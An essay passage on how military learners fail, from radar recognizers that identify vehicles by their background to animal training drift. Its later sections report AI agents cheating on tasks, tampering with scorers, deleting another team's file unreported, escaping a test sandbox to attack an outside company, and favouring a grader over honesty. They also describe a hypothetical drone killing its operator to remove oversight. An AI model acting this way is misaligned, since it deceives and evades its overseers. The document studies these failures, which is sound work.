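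Missing 23 of the 100 targets is still a serious fault in a device meant for deciding what people can ignore, which was the help Cain wanted most. It would have been safer to use the machine to decide which frames to look at first. Interpreters had two hours to report on film from an aircraft mission. If they started with the flagged frames, they would find 77 of the 100 targets in the first 3,720 frames, compared with about 37 if they took the film in random order. The other 23 would be in the frames they looked at afterward.

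Whether this would have helped in practice also depended on how many targets interpreters missed on their own, and the engineers had not tested the recognizer and interpreters on the same pictures. They thought a direct comparison would be best, but that until one was possible they could use pictures researchers had already tested on people. Partway through the project, the CIA had told them to stop designing an operational prototype, though the 1965 request had predicted a useful system in about two years, but NPIC kept paying for research.

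The engineers also wanted every company working on target recognition to use the same library of photographs, showing many kinds of target in different seasons and surroundings. They wrote in the 1966 CIA report that without one, a sponsor could not tell whose machine was better. Each company seemed to have picked test photographs that suited the quirks of its own device, "since good results promote any program".

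## The network that was said to have learned the weather, and radar recognizers that learned the background

In a story often told to students of machine learning, the US Army wants a neural network that can find camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train the network on half of each set, and it classifies the other half without a mistake. Then the Pentagon runs its own tests, and the network does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

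Nobody has found evidence that this happened. But researchers have measured a very similar fault in software that identifies military vehicles in radar images, which can recognize a vehicle's type from the ground around it.

### Where the tank story came from

The earliest known printed version is in Dreyfus and Dreyfus's *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992). The two brothers, both critics of artificial intelligence research, set the story "in the early days of the perceptron", call it a "legend" and name no source. Their version reverses the weather, with sun on the tanks and cloud over the empty woods. They used the story to argue that a network may define a category differently from its designer, and that it would have to resemble the human brain closely to generalize as people do. Hubert Dreyfus repeated the passage almost word for word in a book that year but left out the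 word "legend", as Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* (2015) points out.

Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, told the story differently in *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2011. In his version, someone had developed two rolls of film differently, so one set of pictures was slightly darker, and the perceptron was measuring the total light in each scene. He says the researchers discovered this within hours, but he does not say who they were or where they worked.

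In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had retold the story, and said that the story came from him. About half a century earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, Fredkin had heard a speaker describe how a "random net" could learn to detect tanks in a picture of a field. Fredkin said the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, and suggested that the network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. If he remembered correctly, the weather did differ between the pictures, but he does not say that anyone tested his suggestion.

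*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects these and many other versions. It quotes Chris Brew, who remembered hearing the story in 1984 "with pigeons instead of neural nets". If he remembered correctly, people were telling a version about pigeons years before the Dreyfus brothers printed the story.

### Why it is probably a legend

Gwern, the writer who compiled the collection, and several other people searched for a primary source for years, and none of them found one. Retellings that give a source cite another retelling, usually Dreyfus's, and the citations lead to nothing earlier. The details also vary too much for a real event. The story is set in the 1960s, the 1980s or the 1991 Gulf War, and the tanks may be American, Soviet or plywood. The network may rely on clouds, shadows, the time of day or the film. In some versions a colleague quickly spots the mistake, while in others the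 network fails in front of military officers. The story also has a clear moral and a comic ending, as urban legends usually do.

Gwern thinks Fredkin was probably commenting on the tank detector that Kanal and Randall built at Philco, and that people who retold his question turned it into a finding. The Army had classified the project's final reports, so nobody published a rebuttal. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Fredkin does not name the speaker, and the term "random net" fits Rosenblatt's partly random wiring better than Philco's design.

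The failed search is strong evidence against the detailed story, because a Pentagon trial that embarrassed its contractors should have left some record. It is weaker evidence against the simpler claim that some early network learned the lighting in its pictures, because a laboratory could have made that mistake, corrected it quickly and never written it down. *Detecting Tanks* shows how easily a search can miss relevant work. Kaufman first assumed nobody could have attempted such a project until a few years before 1992, and corrected himself when a reader pointed out Kanal and Randall's 1964 paper.

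Other learners certainly have made this kind of mistake. In his interview, Minsky describes a case he investigated himself. An Italian friend had trained a perceptron to tell scores of Bach chorales from scores of chorales by music students. Minsky noticed that the two sets had different notes in one bottom corner of the page, and his friend confirmed that the machine was using them. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who had students photograph 54 kinds of insect in vials of alcohol, working through one box at a time, with a single kind in each box. The alcohol formed different bubbles on different days, and the network learned to recognize the bubbles.

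Retelling has distorted some real cases too. In a popular story, a network meant to distinguish wolves from dogs learned to detect snow instead. In the original experiment, researchers trained the network badly on purpose to see whether people would notice. Even Gwern's list of real examples includes the Soviet dogs that supposedly followed the smell of diesel.

### Ten vehicles and the ground they stood on

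The best-documented military case involves synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes recorded along an aircraft's flight path into a picture of the ground. It works at night and through cloud. In the picture, a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, with a dark shadow behind it where the vehicle blocked the beam. The surrounding ground returns weaker echoes, called clutter, which appear as speckle.

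In the 1990s, Sandia National Laboratories collected radar images of vehicles for a US programme, Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR). The public set covers ten types of vehicle, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, armoured carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Shaya (2026) reports in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that this set has been the main benchmark for radar recognizers for more than 25 years, and that networks now identify about 99 percent of its test images correctly.

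In the standard test, developers train a network on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal, then test it on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. The two sets share no images, but they show the same types of vehicle on much the same ground, at angles only two degrees apart.

The collectors often recorded all the images of one type of vehicle in the same place. This would have been convenient because a crew could park a vehicle once and image it from every side, much as Dietterich's students emptied one box before opening the next. The sites were all flat grassland, but their radar echoes differed. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, note that the height, density and water content of vegetation all affect its echoes. The public record does not explain exactly how the differences between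 the sites arose.

### Recognizing a vehicle that is not there

Researchers have known for more than twenty years that radar recognizers can learn the background. Shaya credits Schumacher and two co-authors with showing in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods got high MSTAR scores by using the clutter that training and test images shared. In 2018 Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it identified more than 40 percent of the missing vehicles, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing.

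Shaya repeated the experiment with ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image-recognition network. Each image was 128 pixels square, with the vehicle in the middle. In both the training and test images, Shaya blanked out the central 96-by-96 square, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still named the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time. When Shaya blanked out a 64-by-64 square instead, leaving much more ground near the vehicle, the score was 74.9 percent. The clue must therefore have been spread through the ground and not confined to the area beside the vehicle, where tracks or the edge of a shadow might have shown.

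This experiment measures how much information the ground contains, not how much of it a network uses when the vehicle is also in the image. The same network scored 98.5 percent when given only the central 64-pixel square, so it could have been almost as accurate without using the rest of the image.

Belloni and colleagues, in work that Shaya summarizes, came closer to answering the second question. They hid parts of the test images from a network trained on whole images. Its accuracy fell from 98 percent to 27 percent with the vehicle hidden, and to 33 percent with the clutter hidden. The network apparently relied on both, though some of each drop may have occurred simply because it had never been trained on images with parts missing.

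### Dividing the credit between vehicle, shadow and ground

Li and colleagues measured how much each region contributed using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Suppose a network gives the correct vehicle a score of 0 when it is shown nothing, 6 when it is shown only the vehicle, 2 when it is shown only the ground, and 10 when it is shown both. Adding the ground first raises the score by 2, and adding it after the vehicle raises it by 4, so the ground gets the average, 3. By the same method the vehicle gets 7, so the ground's share of the credit is 30 percent.

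The team used three regions (vehicle, shadow and ground), filled the hidden ones with faint noise, and averaged over all six orders in which the regions could be added. They did this for eight networks, four of which appear below.

| Network | Share from ground | Share from vehicle | Share from shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27% | 53% | 20% | 97.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 36% | 45% | 20% | 95.7% |
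| ResNet50 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 50% | 27% | 23% | 98.2% |

ConvNeXt-Tiny had the best test accuracy of the eight networks and also relied most on the ground, which contributed nearly twice as much as the vehicle. AM-CNN scored only one point lower, with the ground contributing about half as much as it did in ConvNeXt-Tiny. A buyer comparing their test scores would have had no reason to suspect this difference. In four of the eight networks, the ground contributed more than the vehicle did.

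One clue was the ratio of each vehicle's brightness to that of the ground around it. This ratio differed between vehicle types in the same way in the training and test images. To remove the clue, Li and colleagues brightened or dimmed the ground in each image to set the ratio at random between 11 and 14 decibels, which makes the vehicle on average about 3.5 to 5 times as bright as the ground. The ground's contribution fell, but the largest networks continued to use it. Changing the ground's brightness does not change its texture, which a network with many weights can memorize.

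These shares are approximate, because a region filled with noise is as unnatural as a blank one, and the outlines that separated vehicle from ground came from computer models that did not always match the image. Still, four kinds of evidence (networks trained on clutter, images with parts hidden, heat maps and Shapley values) all indicate that networks use the ground in MSTAR. The heat maps come from a 2018 study by Heiligers and Huizing, who found that a network with 97.6 percent accuracy relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types.

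### Why the held-back images did not reveal it

The 200 photographs in the tank story show tanks under cloud and empty forest in sunshine, but no tanks in sunshine or empty forest under cloud. A network that detects clouds would therefore give the same answers as one that detects tanks, both on the 100 photographs that the researchers held back and on any number of others from the same days. Ten photographs of the missing combinations would be enough to tell the two networks apart, because the cloud detector would get every one wrong.

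In a few versions of the story, the network fails on the photographs held back from training. This is a mistake, because a network that had learned the weather would pass that test. Failure would point to a different fault, such as memorizing the training pictures.

MSTAR has the same gap. Its test images were taken looking down at 15 degrees instead of 17, but none shows a T-72 parked where the truck stood, or the truck where the T-72 stood. The standard test can therefore show only that a network identifies these vehicles on these patches of grass.

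A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of test. It contains about 97,000 images of 40 civilian vehicles in five settings. Its standard division randomly assigns 70 percent of the images to training and the rest to testing. Shaya found that, with this division, a network could identify 63.3 percent of the test vehicles from the ground alone, compared with 2.5 percent by guessing. The random division makes the test even easier because images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost duplicates, and some end up in both the training and test sets.

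The collection also has an official division by setting. Shaya trained networks on images from two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil. The first column below gives results on images held back from those two settings, and the second gives results on images from a factory, an urban area and woodland.

| What the network saw | Same settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
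| Ground only, with an 80-pixel square blanked out | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Only the 80-pixel square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Only the position of the blank square | 6.9% | 5.2% |

A developer with only the first column would have reported 97 percent accuracy, but in the new settings the network was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Hiding the outer ground raised its accuracy there by 8 points, so the ground was misleading the network.

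The ground-only images could still have contained part of the vehicle's shadow. At 15 degrees, a shadow on level ground is nearly four times as long as the vehicle is high, so a truck's might have extended beyond the blank square. But a truck casts a shadow at a new site too, so if the shadow had supplied most of the clue, the ground-only score should not have fallen from 75.6 percent to 6.9 percent, hardly better than the score from the position of the square alone.

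The ground's share of the failure is harder to determine. Accuracy fell by 74 points between the old settings and the new ones on whole images, and by 64 points with the outer ground hidden. The ground may have done more harm than the 10-point difference suggests, because the 80-pixel square still contained a good deal of it: a typical vehicle's bounding box was 45 pixels on each side and filled less than a third of the square. The vehicles' radar returns may also have been different among walls and trees. The experiment shows that the background reduced accuracy, but it doesn't explain most of the drop.

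### Tests that separate the vehicle from its surroundings

The most realistic test is to record the same vehicles at sites not used in training. It requires no assumption about which clue the network is using, so it can reveal reliance on clues that nobody has thought of. But developers could not tell from a low score alone, such as the 22.8 percent, whether the cause was the ground, the viewing angle or too few training images.

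Swapping backgrounds is a more specific test. An experimenter cuts a T-72 out of its radar image and pastes it onto the ground where a truck stood. If the network now tends to label the image a truck, it has been identifying the ground. Shaya cites a 2023 study by Geng and colleagues in which accuracy on MSTAR fell to between 50 and 60 percent after such a swap. However, the pasted image is not a real radar recording. Cutting out a vehicle can leave a seam, and a real vehicle's echo includes signals that bounced between it and the ground beneath it.

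Masking takes less work because it needs no new images. To test whether the background contains a clue, an experimenter hides the vehicle in every image, trains a new network, and checks whether it does better than chance. The mask must be the same size for every vehicle, or the network could distinguish a bus from a car by the size of the mask. Shaya also trained a network on the mask's position alone. It scored 5.2 percent on the standard ATRNet-STAR test, about twice the chance level, so the position provided some information, but far too little to explain the 63.3 percent.

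Shaya recommends that researchers publish the background-only and vehicle-only scores alongside every accuracy figure, which would take two extra training runs. A high background-only score means that the accuracy figure is not good evidence that the network recognizes vehicles, and that the developers need images from somewhere else. It should not by itself disqualify a recognizer, since the network may not depend on the background.

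It would be better to collect images that lack the clue in the first place. After the insect project, Dietterich advised randomizing the order of the photographs even if nobody knows what might go wrong. For radar images, this would mean parking every type of vehicle at every site. Some methods had scored well on MSTAR even with the targets hidden, and Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017) responded with a new dataset in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*. They used scale models of three armoured vehicles, each about a metre and a half long, and put different backgrounds in the training and test sets. Scale models on a test stand are much easier to rearrange than tanks, but recognizing them does not show that a network can recognize a real tank in a field.

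### A viewing angle can be a clue too

Training images also differ in the angle at which the radar pointed down, and a network can use that angle as a shortcut. Shaya trained a network on images of 30 types of vehicle at both 15 and 60 degrees, and of ten other types only at 15 degrees, then tested it on all 40 types at 60 degrees. It correctly identified the ten types it hadn't been trained on at that angle about 9 percent of the time. A network trained without any 60-degree images did better, at 22.4 percent.

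Adding useful images of other vehicles had made the network worse at recognizing these ten. It had apparently learned that a picture taken from 60 degrees must show one of the 30 types it had been trained on from that angle, and it misidentified 89.5 percent of the images of the other ten as one of those types. It scored 68.6 percent on the 30, so a user might have thought it reasonably competent at steep angles.

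The danger in a weapon is that the network will misidentify a vehicle instead of marking it as unknown. A military library is likely to have images of its own side's vehicles from every angle but of an enemy's from only a few, so the network could mistake an enemy vehicle for a friendly one, or the reverse if the friendly images were the incomplete ones. Software can guard against this without a better network. Because the radar's angle is always known, the software can compare it with the angle of the nearest training image of each vehicle type and refer the picture to an analyst when the difference is large.

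### Newer networks and training methods

Developers hoped that a network first trained on a large, varied collection of radar images would rely more on the vehicle. The designers of one such network, SARATR-X, trained it to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. Shaya then trained it on the vehicle sets. It matched ConvNeXt on whole images but did better with the vehicle removed, scoring 79.2 percent on MSTAR compared with ConvNeXt's 73.3. On ATRNet-STAR's new settings, it scored only 16.8 percent with whole images and 26.1 percent with the outer ground hidden.

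Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does, but the result shows only that it is better at finding clues there when it has nothing else to go on. This would make sense, because a network trained to fill in missing pieces of radar images, which are mostly ground, should become good at modelling ground. The extra training did not solve the problem of new settings. How the two networks compare in those settings is less certain, because ATRNet-STAR reports SARATR-X slightly ahead of ConvNeXt.

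Other researchers have tried to make networks ignore the ground. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) found that the accuracy of two standard networks fell as their images included more background, and proposed a training method to remove its influence. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) introduced SlotSAR, which learns to separate the vehicle from the clutter without anyone marking the outlines, and reported the best results so far on MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR.

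A record score on a standard test is not enough to show that such a method works as intended, because a network can also raise its score by making better use of the background. A smaller drop in performance at new sites would be more convincing evidence. The survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) still lists stable performance on unseen clutter as a goal for future research.

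### Does modern practice prevent the fault?

Gwern argues that a modern network is much less likely to make the mistake in the tank story. Programmers usually adjust the brightness of every picture to a common scale before training. They also flip, crop, brighten and darken the pictures at random, so the network cannot rely on such differences. Most start with a network that has already learned to detect edges and shapes from a million or more photographs taken by many different people. If the network still made the mistake, a heat map of the areas that influenced its answer would show that they were outside the tank. In a 2017 demonstration of such a tool, hiding the sky in a picture of a tank did not affect a standard network's answer, but hiding the tank's treads did.

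This is a good argument about brightness, but Shaya's experiments already used most of these precautions. The software adjusted the contrast of each image, flipped and shifted the images at random, and started from a network trained on photographs. None of this removes the correlation between a vehicle and its patch of grass. When the software flips an image of a T-72, the grass flips with it and still indicates a T-72.

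Li and colleagues found that training ConvNeXt-Tiny first on photographs reduced its use of the ground and raised its test accuracy from 55 to 98 percent. Even after this training, the ground had the 50 percent share shown in the table.

Gwern also points out that biased training data rarely makes a network useless. In a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, a program that had learned to recognize cars in one collection of photographs was 57 percent accurate there and still 36 percent accurate on another collection. Similarly, ConvNeXt's 22.8 percent accuracy on radar images from new settings is nine times the chance level, so it had learned something about vehicles that carried over. Whether that is good enough depends on the job, because a program that sorts holiday photographs can be useful with an error rate that would be unacceptable in a missile.

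Variety in the training data is probably the best of these protections, but it is the hardest to get for radar. Anyone can collect millions of photographs of cars from the internet, but radar images of particular military vehicles require an aircraft, the vehicles and a site to put them on. Even ATRNet-STAR, which is far larger than MSTAR, covers only five settings. Heat maps are easier to produce, but they help only if someone acts on them. Researchers published warnings about MSTAR's clutter in 2004 and 2005, and others kept using its standard test as their main measure of progress.

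Finally, Gwern suggests that the problem tends to correct itself once a system is in use, because each mistake provides a new example for the next round of training. That works when someone notices the mistake and records the right answer, as a radar analyst can when checking the software's reports. But a missile that hits the wrong vehicle destroys its own sensor, and its developers may never learn what it hit unless it sent back its last images or someone inspects the wreck.

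## Learners that earn the reward without doing the task

Keller Breland worked with Skinner on Project Pigeon. In 1947 he and his wife Marian opened a company that trained animals for television, trade shows and the military. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. Some learned a task well and then became steadily worse at it, although the trainers were still rewarding the right behaviour. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes several such failures. These failures resemble specification gaming, in which a learner earns the reward as written without achieving what its designer wanted, except that these animals were losing reward.

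### Coins, capsules and instinct

The Brelands wanted a raccoon to put coins in a metal box for a display about saving money. It easily learned to pick up a coin. When they added the box, it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go and getting its food. Once it had to deposit two coins for each reward, it spent up to several minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse even though it earned no food, and the Brelands gave up the display.

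The Brelands also trained pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually with food after every four or five coins. A pig would work quickly at first. Over weeks or months it began dropping the coins, pushing them along the ground with its snout and tossing them in the air, until it needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. The Brelands suspected the pig wasn't hungry enough and made it much hungrier, but the behaviour grew stronger. Eventually the pig worked too slowly to earn enough food for the day, and the same problem developed repeatedly in other pigs.

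In another display, chickens had to peck a toy capsule off the end of a slide. About a fifth of them began dragging the capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor, almost always after the capsules had started rolling down the slide. The birds had trained on stationary capsules, so chickens that failed in the show would have passed a test with stationary capsules.

Breland and Breland called the pattern instinctive drift, because "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior". The animals were treating the coins much as they would treat food. Pigs root for it, and a raccoon may rub a crayfish to remove its shell.

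Later researchers explained this as a conflict between two kinds of learning. According to *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, an animal learns which action brings a reward through instrumental learning, and comes to respond to whatever signals the reward through Pavlovian learning. The raccoon's coin signalled food, so it became valuable in itself. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* argues that the coin's value alone does not explain the rubbing, and that animals also have an inborn tendency to treat valuable objects in particular ways. Its example is pigeons that began pecking at a light that came on just before food, although the food would have arrived anyway.

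Skinner's bomb-guidance apparatus may have benefited from the same tendency. Pigeons eat by pecking, so instinct and training both encouraged the bird to peck at the image. In contrast, a raccoon's instinct was to hold on to the object that signalled food, but the task required it to let go.

Marian Breland later recalled that Skinner at first took "The Misbehavior of Organisms" as a rejection of operant conditioning. In an interview quoted in CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, she said she and her husband had meant only that trainers should also study how each species behaves.

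### How drift differs from a loophole

The raccoon's reward was well designed, because the Brelands wanted coins in the box and fed the animal for putting them there. If a feeder had instead released food whenever a coin broke a light beam across the top of the box, the raccoon could have kept earning food by dipping one coin in and out while the box stayed empty, which would have been specification gaming.

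A trainer can tell a loophole from instinctive drift by recording both the rewards and the results. With a loophole, the rewards stay high or rise while the results get worse, whereas with instinctive drift both fall. Rewriting the reward can close a loophole, but it would not have helped with the pigs, which were already going hungry because they played with the coins. The Brelands sometimes changed the task instead. They wanted chickens to stand still on a platform, but more than half scratched at it, so the Brelands turned the scratching into a "dancing chicken" act.

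Drift could also affect military animals. The paper mentions porpoises and whales that swallowed the balls and inner tubes they were supposed to handle. If a sea lion began to play with its grabbing device, the navy would need to watch for a gradual decline in performance over months, which a single qualifying test would miss.

### The drone that attacked its operator

*Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, by Robinson and Bridgewater, reports a talk given at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The speaker, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, was in charge of AI testing and operations for the US Air Force. He described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, while a human gave the final "go" or "no-go". Hamilton said that training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites, and that it attacked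 the operator because the no-go decisions got in the way. When the trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, he said, the drone destroyed the communications tower that relayed the orders.

After the story spread widely, Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken. He said that the Air Force had never run the simulation and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military.

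A simple example reproduces the scoring problem it describes. Suppose ten sites are worth one point each, and the operator forbids attacks on three. The drone can obey and earn at most seven points, or it can first kill the operator or cut the radio link and then attack all ten sites.

| What the drone does | No penalty | 5-point penalty for killing the operator | No penalty, but each attack on a site needs a "go" |
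|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Kills the operator first | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Cuts the link first | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The penalty makes killing the operator a bad choice, but cutting the link still scores three points more than obeying. In Hamilton's story, the drone could evidently attack unless someone stopped it, so it gained by silencing the operator. Under the rule in the last column, the drone cannot fire at a site without permission, so it gains nothing by killing the operator or cutting the link. It might still gain by making a forbidden site look like a permitted one, if the operator relies on its reports.

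The table shows which behaviour the score favours, but a program still has to find that behaviour. A program that learns by trial and error would have to attack the operator in some training runs and collect the extra points. This could happen only in a simulator where the drone can hit the operator and the no-go orders stop once it does. The trainers could see these attacks in the records before anyone built a real drone. A program that can plan from general knowledge might find the behaviour without such practice.

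Hamilton's story illustrates why it's unwise to reward a weapon only for destroying targets. Nobody ran the simulation, so the story cannot show that any drone has behaved this way or how likely one would be to do so. Evidence about real behaviour has to come from tests of working software.

### How often software agents cheat

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a file editor. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 software environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

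| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The test counts several kinds of behaviour as cheating, including tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. This harmed the people sharing the store, which is a different fault from altering a score. The overall rates do not break cheating down by kind.

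The rates are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Each of the five runs of a scenario gives the agent the same loophole, so the small number of scenarios limits the precision. The order of models with similar scores therefore means little, but the uncertainty cannot explain the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 percent. Models with broadly similar training can evidently differ widely in how often they cheat.

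A tester also has to notice the cheating. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a language model that reads the full record of each run and flags actions that break the rules. This monitor misses some cases, so the institute treats its reported cheating rates as lower bounds.

Telling an agent not to cheat helps, but it can also redirect the cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With the standard instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more. The remaining cheating shifted from searching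 the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. This measured shift resembles the part of Hamilton's story in which a penalty for one route leads to another.

The closest real parallel to an agent attacking outside its assigned task occurred in July 2026. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. No weapon was involved, but the incident shows that agents seeking a better score can enter systems their developers never meant them to touch.

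Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, a third of the agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

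Agents that share their work can acquire the same fault, and then they may not catch it when they check one another. Skinner's pigeons could also acquire a shared fault, because his rule was to punish the bird that disagreed with the others.

### Models that follow the grader

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores each attempt and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its users want or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the users want, the two kinds of model behave identically, so more tests of the same kind can't distinguish them.

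In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its grader or its users when the two disagree. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of computer code and that users preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured how often each used the first style. If the copies followed the grader, the first copy would use that style much more often than the second.

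Changing only the grader's supposed preference would not have been enough, because a model could reasonably infer that users shared it. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the instructions, since a capable model might recognize a test and behave accordingly.

The researchers first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party, either the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most comparisons. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers plausibly attribute this to weak training, but the result leaves some doubt about how well the method detects loyalty to users.

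They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. Later versions absorbing the documents better probably does not explain the increase, because that should also have produced larger effects in conflicts between users and OpenAI's leadership, and those effects changed comparatively little.

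In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could then complete its programming task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
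|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's rate was already close to 87 percent before it had read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task did not make it much more dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior far more, making it keep its promise in 91 percent of runs. A developer who saw only those runs might have concluded that the model was honest.

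Højmark and colleagues separated the grader's preferences from everyone else's, much as a double-blind test separates what a mine dog smells from what its handler expects. Their results are strong evidence that this training run increased the model's sensitivity to its grader. They are weaker evidence about released models, which have had safety training, and provide no direct evidence about software that flies an aircraft.

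### Which military learners could do this

A recognizer trained on fixed labels can't act to raise its score. Murray's Perceptron could not change the label on a silhouette, choose an easier picture or interfere with the trainer. It could use a shortcut, as radar networks did when they identified vehicles by the ground around them, but its score still depended on matching the labels.

An agent trained by reward over many steps can affect what happens next, and sometimes what the scorer measures. Training may reinforce any sequence of actions that ends in a high score. The trained animals were agents in this sense, though a harnessed pigeon had far fewer options than a program with internet access. The last column of the table below lists loopholes that their training could have allowed. Apart from the imaginary drone's, these are only possibilities, and nobody has shown that any behaviour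 was a response to one.

| Military learner | Kind of training | Possible way to earn the reward without the task |
|---|---|---|
| Pigeons that steered bombs or simulators | Reward for actions | Agreeing with the other birds to avoid punishment |
| Soviet anti-tank dogs | Reward for actions | Running under a Soviet tank |
| Mine dogs | Reward or shock for actions | Following the handler's cues, or sitting too often to avoid shocks |
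| Navy dolphins and sea lions | Reward for actions | Giving a report without searching, if nobody checks |
| Sea Hunt pigeons | Reward for actions | Pecking constantly, if stray pecks cost nothing |
| Perceptron, Philco's tank detector and the CIA contractor's classifiers | Fixed labels | None |
| Radar vehicle recognizers | Fixed labels | None |
| Hamilton's imaginary drone | Reward for actions | Killing the operator or cutting the link |

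The image-recognition software that some drones carry is usually the same kind of learner as the radar recognizers, because its developers train it on labelled pictures. When it steers the drone, its outputs affect what the camera records next, but no reward has taught it to exploit that. If developers also train the flight controls by reward in a simulator, the recognizer can rely on a shortcut while the controls exploit a loophole in the reward, and testers would have to check for each fault separately.

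The evidence on cheating by software agents is most relevant to weapons that such agents control or help to build. A developer might ask an agent to train a tank recognizer and reward the agent if the recognizer scores well on a test. The agent, though not the recognizer itself, could cheat by copying the test images into the training set or altering the scoring program. The recognizer would then appear far more reliable than it was. The developer could guard against this by keeping the final test images and the scoring program on a computer the agent cannot reach.

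## Drones with learned terminal guidance in the Russia–Ukraine war

The closest modern counterpart to the pigeon in the nose cone is a camera and a small computer that keep a drone on its target after the pilot loses contact with the drone. Engineers call this terminal guidance, meaning steering in the last part of a weapon's flight, after the target has been selected. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, Ukrainian units strike targets with more than 70 systems that use AI and computer vision, and the ministry wants every drone on the front line to have them.

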